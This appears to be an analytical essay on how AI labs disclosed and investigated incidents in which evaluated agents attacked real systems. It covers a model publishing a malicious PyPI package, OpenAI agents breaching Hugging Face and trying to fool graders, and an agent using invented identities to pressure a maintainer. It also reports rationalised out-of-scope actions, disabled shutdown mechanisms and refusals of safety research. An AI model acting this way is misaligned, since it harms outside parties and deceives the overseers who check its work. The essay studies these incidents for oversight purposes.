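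Publishing transcripts has considerable research value. In July, Anthropic relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs, and took six weeks to say so publicly. Outsiders with a transcript could have raised the problem sooner. Anthropic also released the run that worried it most rather than a more flattering one.

Privacy is the strongest reason to withhold a transcript. The transcript records everything the agent saw, which may include customers' data and passwords that still work. Removing these by hand from a run of up to 34 hours is slow, and software may miss some. In the Opus 4.7 case, the model attacked a company partly because its name matched the fictional target's, so blacking out both names would hide part of the reason for the attack. Replacing both with the same invented name would keep the match visible, although other details in the transcript might still identify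 the company.

Too much redaction can also make a model's behaviour look more excusable than it was. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the responses the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to recognise that the responses came from real systems. If a lab removes every address and company name, readers can't judge for themselves whether the systems looked real. A label such as "a real company's login page" would protect the victim and keep the evidence.

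The risk of misuse varies a lot between incidents. Criminals would learn little from a transcript of Claude getting in through a weak password. OpenAI's agents found new flaws and combined them, so their transcripts could serve as instructions, or as training material for a weaker model. Fixing the flaws removes only part of that danger. For the most capable attacks, probably only vetted readers should receive the complete record.

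Labs also have commercial reasons for secrecy. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw chain of thought from users. A competitor could learn something from a thousand long transcripts, but probably not much from one or two. Protecting trade secrets therefore justifies withholding some material, but not all of it.

OpenAI published excerpts of its agents' reasoning. Slides from its conference talk in August included some, and Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) quotes one in which an agent is surprised to find that it has administrator rights. In the longer version that OpenAI published later that month, the agent goes on to consider creating an administrator account. The shorter excerpt reads like a lucky discovery because it leaves out what the agent considered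 doing with those rights.

Other excerpts in the August post have gaps. In one, an agent writes that attacking Hugging Face is "arguably unauthorized", with an ellipsis on either side. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI cut a few words or several pages, or whether the agent argued against itself in the omitted text. OpenAI also made up one message to illustrate how agents communicated. It labelled the message as hypothetical, but readers have to trust OpenAI's claim that the example is "highly representative".

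For a serious incident, a lab should publish at least one complete transcript, with redactions. If that would be too dangerous, it should publish continuous passages from the points where the agent could have stopped, and let vetted readers see the rest. Anthropic's agreement with METR goes further by giving METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permission to question staff. Vetted access can't fully replace publication, because few people get it and the lab may limit what they can publish. OpenAI, for example, could redact METR's report.

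### How to mark a redaction

When a lab removes something, it should say so and explain what kind of thing it removed and why. Willison quotes fragments of the agents' code from Hugging Face's timeline in which short labels replace an internet address and the harmful part of a command, so readers can see what is missing and guess why. OpenAI calls one company "Organization 1" in its report, which shows readers that it withheld the company's name and what the company does, but it doesn't explain why this company is anonymous when Modal isn't.

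The label for a redacted detail has to be vague enough not to reveal it. "A hospital's patient database" could identify a victim if only one hospital reported a breach that month, so "a customer database" would be safer.

A lab should explain why it withheld a detail, because some reasons are temporary. If it removes a passage because a flaw has no fix yet, it should restore the passage once customers have had time to update, and record the change in its log of corrections. A victim's privacy may justify a permanent redaction. For the malicious package, Anthropic could have written: "We have withheld the package's name until August 15, because it would identify a company that is still replacing its passwords." Owners of the other 14 systems would then have known when to look again, and could have objected that two weeks was too long.

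## What can a lab say about why the model did it?

Even a complete transcript doesn't explain why a model acted as it did. In the summer's first statements, the explanations proved less reliable than the facts. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real companies because it believed they were part of a simulation. OpenAI wrote that its agents had been looking for the answers to a test. Later investigations undermined Anthropic's explanation and complicated OpenAI's.

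### Five claims in one sentence

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. The explanation "Claude uploaded the package because it thought the internet was simulated" combines several claims that need different evidence. The table lists them separately.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model did | It published a malicious package | Logs, checked against records the agent couldn't alter, such as PyPI's | Logs may be incomplete or falsified |
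| What it wrote in its chain of thought | It wrote that the internet was simulated | The transcript, including the text around each quotation | The text may leave out what drove the action |
| What it represented internally | Its internal activity sometimes suggested that the internet was real | Interpretability tools, preferably more than one, with a comparison case | The tools can produce plausible but false readings |
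| What it would have done had the facts differed | It would have gone ahead despite stronger signs that the internet was real | Many replays with one fact changed | A replay never fully reproduces the original situation |
| What in training produced the tendency | Leaving out certain exercises made biased reasoning more likely | Versions of the model trained with and without the suspected cause | Training is expensive, and several causes may combine |

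A lab can usually describe the model's actions and written reasoning within days, because it needs only the records. Replays take longer, and gathering evidence about training may require training another version of the model.

A lab can easily mistake a model's written reasoning for a report of what the model believed. If a lab says that a model attacked a company because it believed the company was fictional, the lab implies that the model would have stopped had it known the company was real. Nobody can establish that by reading the transcript. The lab has to run the model again with information showing that the company is real and see whether it stops.

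### How Anthropic changed its mind

In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude, having been told that it had no internet access, had taken real systems for part of the exercise, "arguably reasonably". It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.)

The same post contained reasons for doubt. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year.

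In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now saw two forms of misalignment in the incidents. One was biased reasoning, in which Claude interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system by showing each reply, out of context, to fresh copies of the model. The copies rated 79% of the replies as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated a reply as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It treated 72% of the replies as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real.

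Some of this gap comes from the comparison itself. Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each reply looked real, which nobody had asked the original. The copies also hadn't read the prompt, which had given the original a fair reason to doubt any single reply. But the test does show that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, so a lack of ability can't explain its mistake.

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and inserted questions. Shortly after Mythos 5 settled on its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers. By its 250th action the figure had dropped to about 15%, and it was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. Over the same period, the model received more evidence that the internet was real.

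The model's answers also depended on the stated audience. It admitted possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't see. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

These contradictions show that at least some of the answers weren't honest reports of what the model believed, but they don't show which ones. Anthropic also found that the wording of a question changed the answers. So a lab that published only one question and answer could make the same model look innocent or guilty, depending on which one it chose.

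In resampling, researchers rerun the model from a chosen point in the transcript, often with the evidence changed, and count how often it acts differently. This method doesn't rely on the model's account of itself. The table compares Mythos 5, at the point where it was about to commit to the package, with Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a company whose name resembled its fictional target's.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Went ahead without the change | Went ahead with the change |
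|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner on the company's system forbidding access | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 69% | 0% |

With the stronger signs, Mythos 5 said in about 88% of replays that the target might be real, up from 11%, but it went ahead as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of replays.

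Opus 4.7 needs a different explanation. When asked during the attack, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had permission to attack. It changed course when Anthropic gave it evidence about permission, but evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. So Anthropic's July account, which centred on false beliefs about what was real, focused on the wrong belief for this model. Opus 4.7 raised ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays, but when Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack, it conceded every time that nobody had.

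In another experiment, whose result other labs can use directly, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after reading it. Its recent actions seem to have outweighed an instruction it would otherwise have followed.

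Anthropic's last method was interpretability, which examines a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes. One tool turns activations into a paragraph of English. Anthropic applied it to 234 actions in which Mythos 5 wrote that its environment was simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the paragraph described a real environment. A second tool measures how closely activations resemble the pattern that usually comes before a given word. It found signs of words such as "perhaps" slightly more often where the model wrote that its environment was simulated than in comparable text (11.6% of positions against 8.2%).

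This is weak evidence, and Anthropic presents it as such. The first tool can produce false statements. Some of its paragraphs described the model as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was openly writing an argument for continuing, so the tool may only have summarised that text.

Anthropic has most confidence in the chain of thought and the follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience with them. But these methods, unlike the others, depend on the model reporting its reasons honestly, and whether it does is in dispute. The case for the September account therefore rests on several imperfect methods agreeing. Anthropic also had AI models classify most of the outputs and couldn't check them all, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage.

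The tests are good evidence that a mistaken belief doesn't explain what Mythos 5 did, but they don't show that it knew the truth and lied. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. A disclosure claiming that Claude "knew" would repeat July's mistake in the other direction.

### A stop that may have been luck

In the third incident, Anthropic's internal research model, the newest of the three models, recognised that its target was real and stopped without being asked. Anthropic wrote in July that this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three isolated incidents couldn't prove it.

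In September, Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had stopped. The model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had the same independent chance of backing off in every ten actions, it would have had about a 43% chance of doing so within the next 100. But Anthropic doesn't know whether the decisions are independent. If they are closely linked, a model that doesn't back off at first might continue indefinitely.

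The real company's name did matter. The model never stopped when Anthropic replaced the name with a fictitious one, and always stopped when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real. A lab could therefore write that the model stopped after recognising a real company, but not that it generally stops when it recognises one, because in most replays it didn't stop.

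Any disclosure that credits a model with restraint should report how often the model shows the same restraint in replays. The same goes for bad behaviour, since one attack doesn't show whether the model would attack in most runs or only one in a thousand.

### What were OpenAI's agents looking for?

On July 21, OpenAI wrote that "all evidence" suggested its models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym", and that they had broken into Hugging Face to get test solutions. METR came to a different conclusion in August. Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so most of them had little need to steal answers.

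The agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would examine their transcripts. They expected this check to reject any flag obtained in an unintended way, so they didn't simply submit the flags they had. Much of their work went into fooling the check, and they attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the scoring worked. According to METR, OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting those flags.

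METR had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Agents could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

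Around 60% of the agents mainly wanted information about the scorer, and roughly 30% mainly wanted solutions or transcripts. The exact split is uncertain because METR didn't check these classifications closely and found the two motives hard to separate, since an agent might want a transcript to learn about the scoring. But the message board supports METR's overall account, because most of the assignments one leading coordinator gave out were about making cheating look legitimate.

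The difference affects what a lab should fix. If the agents had attacked only to get the answers, keeping the answers off the internet might have removed the reason for the attack. These agents could already produce the answers, so that precaution would have done little to prevent it.

OpenAI's phrase "a rather narrow testing goal" also fits poorly with how the agents treated one another. Some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent reasoned that its own chances were already poor, concluded "Sacrifice rational," and agreed to end its run early for an experiment, even though it had a very large budget left.

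OpenAI still wrote in its August report that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", though it also described their attempts to fool the graders. The more general claim that the agents were trying to get a passing score by unintended means fits both accounts. On July 21, OpenAI could have written that the agents had searched Hugging Face for material related to the test, and left their reasons for later.

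METR's account also depends on what the agents wrote. OpenAI had deactivated the main model, so METR couldn't rerun it. In a useful replay, METR would have told the agents that nobody would check their transcripts. If the agents had then submitted their flags and left Hugging Face alone, METR's explanation would be much stronger.

### What AISI declined to say

AISI was more cautious than either lab in its first statement. It wrote in August that it couldn't be certain when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. AISI described its evidence as "a mixed picture".

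AISI was less cautious about motive. It wrote that the agent had acted to complete its task, and that deception had emerged as a by-product. This was a reasonable inference, because the agent's attempts to get malicious code accepted were connected to the challenge it had been given. But AISI could have labelled it as an inference.

In October, AISI published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had attempted the supply-chain attack. Its researchers had re-created the test in simulation. Any such re-creation makes it hard to test whether the model believed its target was real, because a model that concludes it is in a simulation is right. Even a model told that its target is real may have good reason to doubt it.

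The agent's dishonesty is easier to establish than its beliefs. The record shows that it used invented identities to pressure a maintainer, which was dishonest whatever it thought of the maintainer.

The agent's beliefs might still affect how seriously to take the dishonesty. In September, Anthropic reported on a simulated hacking test that reproduced behaviour from both its own incidents and AISI's. In 76% of the runs where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but wrote that the people were bots or actors. It never wrote that both were real. A real maintainer gets the same message whatever the agent believes, though lying to a supposed actor may seem less serious than lying to a person. In the same test, the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often that they were in a simulation,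 and did severe harm only when they had said they were in one.

### When a closer look finds an innocent explanation

Model forensics is the investigation of why a model took a worrying action. A 2026 paper proposed the term, and an accompanying post, *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, explains the reasons for it. Suppose a model deletes the code that monitors it. A simple filter on destructive commands may be enough if the model was confused and trying to make the system faster, but a model that was trying to escape oversight will probably find a way around the filter.

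The post lists ten worrying behaviours that turned out to have more innocent explanations. For example:

- Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results after testers planted defamatory material about Anthropic. It had apparently taken the material for a prompt injection (an attempt to control a model through text it reads), which its training had taught it to ignore.
- Models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. They were confused about which of two instructions came first, and stopped doing it when researchers clarified that shutdown had priority.
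- Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, reported on tests in which Claude models refused to help with some safety research. Anthropic investigated similar refusals and found that the model may have suspected an attempt to bypass its safeguards.

These cases are a good reason not to announce a motive in the first week. They don't show how often worrying behaviour is innocent, because the post's purpose was to collect innocent examples. In Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5, by contrast, the most forgiving explanation came first and a worse one emerged from the tests.

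Investigators can test an explanation for a model's behavior by making predictions that could fail. In one case study, Kimi K2 Thinking had to make a small change to a software library, but existing errors blocked it. In 13% of runs, the model violated its instructions by bypassing the block instead of fixing the errors. If it was avoiding work, it should do this less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it was also hiding its conduct, then it should choose a narrow review, which would miss the workaround, more often after cheating than after honest work, but it didn't. The researchers concluded that the model was lazy and found no substantial evidence of misalignment, but warned that the prediction about concealment could have failed for other reasons.

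The post calls a bad action misalignment if the model took it knowing that it violated the user's intent, and a mistake if the model didn't realise that it was causing harm. By this definition, the attack on Hugging Face looks like misalignment. METR found that agents often wrote that their actions were out of scope. One noted this and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

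The malicious package is harder to classify, because Mythos 5 kept writing that nothing was real but acted much the same when there were stronger signs that the situation was real. Sources also label similar behaviour differently. The post counts Mythos Preview's overly aggressive actions among its innocent cases, because the model was too eager to finish the user's task. In September, Anthropic cited similar behaviour by the same model as an earlier example of recklessness, which it classes as misalignment. OpenAI wrote in August that its models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which could mean several things. A lab that uses the word "misaligned", or denies that it applies, needs to define it.

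This kind of investigation also needs material that labs may not keep. Besides the transcript, the post recommends snapshots of the files the model was working with. These snapshots can't restore an outside website to how it was when the model used it, so a lab should say which parts of a replay it had to simulate.

### What training contributed

OpenAI looked for the origins of the attack in the models' training and found that cheating had increased during the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. OpenAI also found that agents had learned to probe their surroundings when the expected tools didn't work, and that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen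 sharply.

This explanation is plausible, and trends in the training data support it, but OpenAI didn't report testing it by training a comparable model without those rewards. The nearest thing to a test came from Anthropic, which had deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in flawed exercises that encouraged cheating. In a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident, this version attacked Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. The result supports OpenAI's explanation, although it comes from a different model and Anthropic deliberately made the hacking easy.

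Anthropic was less successful in explaining its own incident. It found no single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and milder forms of that reasoning hadn't increased during training. But it identified one decision that probably made the problem worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises in which a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic chose the version without these exercises, which staff found more usable. That version's alignment scores were slightly worse, but within the usual variation.

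Anthropic now calls the decision a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training and continued training it with a broader set of such exercises. In simulated tests, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. This is the best evidence about training in any of the summer's disclosures, but it doesn't prove that the exercises would have prevented the PyPI attack. Anthropic published it even though it reflected badly on the company's judgement.

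### Blaming only the configuration

A lab can also make the opposite error of blaming the test environment and not addressing the model's behaviour. Anthropic's July post tended to do this. OpenAI attributed internet access in some of Irregular's tests of its models to "a testing-environment misconfiguration". Such statements can accurately explain how the model reached the internet without explaining what it did there.

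A lab can test whether the choice of model mattered by replaying the same situation with different models. Anthropic gave several models the Mythos 5 transcript up to the point where it committed to the package. Mythos 5 declined to take the next step in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in all of them. The models faced the same open connection, so the configuration can't account for the difference. But the ranking isn't fixed, since Opus 5 almost never declined at a similar point in the internal research model's transcript.

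Changing the situation while keeping the same model shows that the configuration mattered too. The internal research model went looking for other targets after its assigned one shut down. In replays where Anthropic gave it a way to end an impossible task without penalty, it gave up within four turns every time. During the actual incident involving the early version of Opus 4.6, the model tried to quit, but a fault in the harness blocked the command, and it tried seven more times. The broken command explains much of that incident.

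OpenAI's evidence also implicates both. Its models had never solved 22% of ExploitGym tasks, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found in early experiments that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions it uses for customers. Impossible tasks and sparse instructions made the attack more likely, but they didn't require the agents to attack anybody. An agent could have reported that its task was impossible.

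AISI handled this question well in August. It listed its own contributions to the incident, then explained that the faulty prompt couldn't fully account for the model's behaviour because it had also appeared in runs with sound instructions. A lab should publicly report what happened when it changed the model and when it changed the setup, or say that it hasn't yet tried.

### "Believed", "wanted" and "deceived"

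Some researchers would avoid such words for AI models altogether. A model may represent one thing at one point in its text and the opposite a few words later. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that looking for a single, human-like motive may make little sense. Mythos 5's answers about harm changed with the wording of the question and the supposed audience, so "Mythos 5 believed" suggests more consistency than Anthropic found. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

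Words like "believed" and "decided" can also shift blame. "Claude believed it was in a simulation" makes an attack sound like an honest mistake. "The agents decided to attack Hugging Face" leaves out the people who switched off the safeguards and let the evaluation continue after an alert. Headline writers are likely to repeat these verbs without the qualifications.

The argument for explaining behaviour by a model's beliefs is that such explanations are short and often predict what the model will do. If Opus 4.7 "believed it had permission", then clearly refusing permission should stop it, and a note from the operator did stop it. Another lab couldn't have worked out what to put in its prompts from a description of the model's activations. The post defends talk of motives on similar grounds, treating a motive as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour in many situations.

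Under that defence, a lab should use "believed" or "wanted" only when it has tested a prediction that follows from the word, and it should describe the test nearby. Without such a test, the lab can say the model "wrote that" something, which is accurate and no harder to read.

"Deceived" needs less evidence about the model's internal state. A lab can fairly use it when an agent made a false statement, the record shows the agent had the correct information, and the statement served to get someone to do something. AISI's agent meets this standard because it had created the false identities itself. Avoiding the word there would make the incident sound milder than it was. The lab should separately state what it knows about whether the agent thought its victim was real, because "deceived" doesn't cover that.

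### One sentence at three strengths

Here is how Anthropic could have described the malicious package as its evidence improved.

A lab that has only the logs and the transcript could write, "Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI after writing that it was in a simulation. We do not yet know whether it would have stopped if it had been certain the internet was real."

After replaying the incident with altered evidence, a lab can say, "Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI while writing that it was in a simulation. In replays, strengthening the signs that the internet was real did not make it less likely to go ahead. Only an explicit statement stopped it from using the same route."

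If the lab has also run experiments on training, it can say, "Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI mainly because it kept pursuing its task despite signs that the internet was real. We probably made this tendency worse by leaving out training exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure."

Only the last version gives a cause. It keeps "probably" because Anthropic measured the effect of the exercises in simulated tests but never reran the whole incident with a model that had received them.

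## Who should check the lab's account?

Anthropic found the flaws in its July explanation itself, but METR challenged OpenAI's account of what its agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. Outsiders can improve on a lab's account of its own incident. How far readers should rely on them depends on what the lab let them see and publish.

### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, who worked for METR under contract. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29, eight days after the company's announcement, and started work in its offices that evening. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they pointed out gaps in the data, which brought the total to six days.

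The agreement limited them to seven questions:

- Which models took part, and were they meant for release?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
- Did they work together, and how?
- Did the test itself, ExploitGym, contribute to their behaviour?

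The first six questions resemble ones METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the last one. The request was reasonable because many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. But the answer could also shift some of the blame from OpenAI's models to a benchmark other people had built, so readers should know which questions came from the lab.

For its first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the agents' main message board, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

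METR checked how complete the larger set was by choosing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript each one came from. It concluded that it had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so it estimated that it had a bit over 90% of the activity itself. These percentages are much more useful to a reader than a count of transcripts, because a lab could hand over a thousand transcripts and leave out the ten worst.

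### What METR didn't check

OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, which left out the agents' first escapes in May and their July 19 intrusion into OpenAI's own research cluster. Almost all the evidence METR read was from July 7 or later.

The agreement also excluded several subjects. METR was not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, or the company's investigation and planned fixes. It did not look into how training had produced the behaviour, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The alert of June 27, after which staff let the run continue, fell within the agreed dates, but none of the seven questions covered how staff responded to it.

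OpenAI published its own report on the same day as METR's and drew on METR's work in writing it. But METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was out of scope, so METR's involvement doesn't mean it approved the report. For example, METR's involvement isn't evidence for OpenAI's claim that its monitoring would have caught the attack a day early. METR did think it likely that OpenAI's usual cyber safeguards would have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it didn't test this.

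### Terms that affect how far to trust the report

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though it had agreed from the start that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work in general. The two worked out wording to mark the redactions. METR states on the first page that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing "important to our conclusions". Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether a fact is missing because nobody found it or because the lab took it out. But this assurance covers only what matters to METR's own conclusions. One of the redactions it notes concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model, which is important to anyone asking where the behaviour came from.

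METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased others in curly brackets. The brackets usefully show readers which words are the agents' own, but the restriction was still a bad one, because readers have to trust METR's paraphrase in places where an agent's exact wording might change their view of its intentions.

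OpenAI also commented on drafts, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. The published report doesn't identify each of those changes.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and three people couldn't read them in six days, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This was the biggest weakness in the evidence, because Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

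METR caught one Sol analysis agent missing a large amount of data for a chart and another inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. More worryingly, Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-looking description. Sol's summary didn't make clear that the change was malicious. The attacker had approval from a message board whose members were the other attackers, and when METR had another Sol agent review the case, it cited that approval as a reason the first summary might have been too harsh.

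METR found no case of Sol lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one. METR could not have done the work in that time without AI help, but a second model could have repeated some of the analysis. An open-weight model from another developer could have run on OpenAI's own computers, so no transcript would have had to leave the company.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its policy for such work, but it accepted free computing credits and used about $400,000 worth. Nobody on the team profited from the credits, but the investigators depended on the company they were investigating for the means to read the evidence. OpenAI raised the rate limit on their use of Sol tenfold between the first visit and the last, but a less cooperative company could have left it unchanged.

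METR's most important admission, made in a footnote, is that it was aware its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. METR stands by its substantive claims, and it was evidently willing to disagree with its host, since the report contradicts OpenAI on the agents' main motive. Still, a reader should probably trust the report's facts more than its emphasis, and shouldn't take a mild tone as evidence that the incident was mild.

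### What later agreements allow

Anthropic's September agreement gave METR broader access, including to transcripts from other periods. The agreement helped before METR had published anything, because preparing the files led Anthropic to discover its fourth incident. But METR doesn't appear to have published its review of Anthropic's incidents by early December.

METR has since published two other reviews of Anthropic, and they show that a lab's right to redact is a poor predictor of how much it will remove. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic redact any part of it or veto it entirely. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

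METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had much deeper access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic probably redacted more than it had in the earlier review because this one examined how it builds its models, while the earlier one relied only on a risk report. An investigation into how training led to an incident would raise the same commercial concerns.

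In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people with company equipment, desks and internal tools. Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions, a change that Boero (2026) reported under the headline *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it will show the evidence to outsiders who can publish their conclusions. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture on narrower terms, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

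Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. The other three will test OpenAI's models, evaluations or monitoring and report publicly.

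The table compares METR's August investigation with three of the later arrangements.

| Arrangement | Access | Scope | Redaction and delay | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | About 1,300 transcripts, board messages, nine researchers; not the main model | Seven questions about the agents' behaviour | OpenAI could redact non-public information; thirty raw excerpts | Own report, describing its terms and important redactions |
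| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people with employee-like access | Risk assessments | Anthropic can require some redactions | Own reports, with no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and staff | Whether models try to subvert human control | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable; it can ask for a delay | Two reports; what staff say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
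| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Six weeks; a few models, raw chains of thought, selected tests | OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions or a delay | Own report, but nothing on internal-only models |

OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak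 to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The November agreements were not written for incident investigations, and two of their terms would cause serious problems if a lab used the agreements for that purpose. One of them, the ban on publishing results about internal-only models, would have removed most of the substance from METR's August report, because about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

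The other problem is that Apollo couldn't publish what staff told it unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a team saw agents using a message board in May, the best independent evidence might be in Slack. Apollo could at least say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and explain how that limited its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the deal.

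Transluce negotiated two further protections that would suit an incident investigation. It will publish what access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. The committee, but not the public, can then see whether OpenAI's staff removed anything for a bad reason.

Delays in publishing assessors' findings need a limit. In principles published in September, OpenAI asks assessors to give a company time to fix problems before publishing them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That makes sense for a flaw that attackers could use. A finding that managers ignored an alert wouldn't help attackers, so the same reason for delay doesn't apply.

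### Should investigators have legal powers?

In July, before it had seen any of OpenAI's evidence, METR proposed that independent researchers lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth, The Decoder reported. METR wanted them to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the behaviour. Ideally, the lab would also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

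In August METR got transcripts and interviews, but not the training data or access to the main model, which OpenAI said it had closed even to its own researchers. Closing the model may have been a sensible precaution, but it also kept METR from examining the most important source of evidence. METR had acknowledged in July that a full investigation could take months and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. Its investigation at OpenAI was the narrower kind, and nobody has announced a full one.

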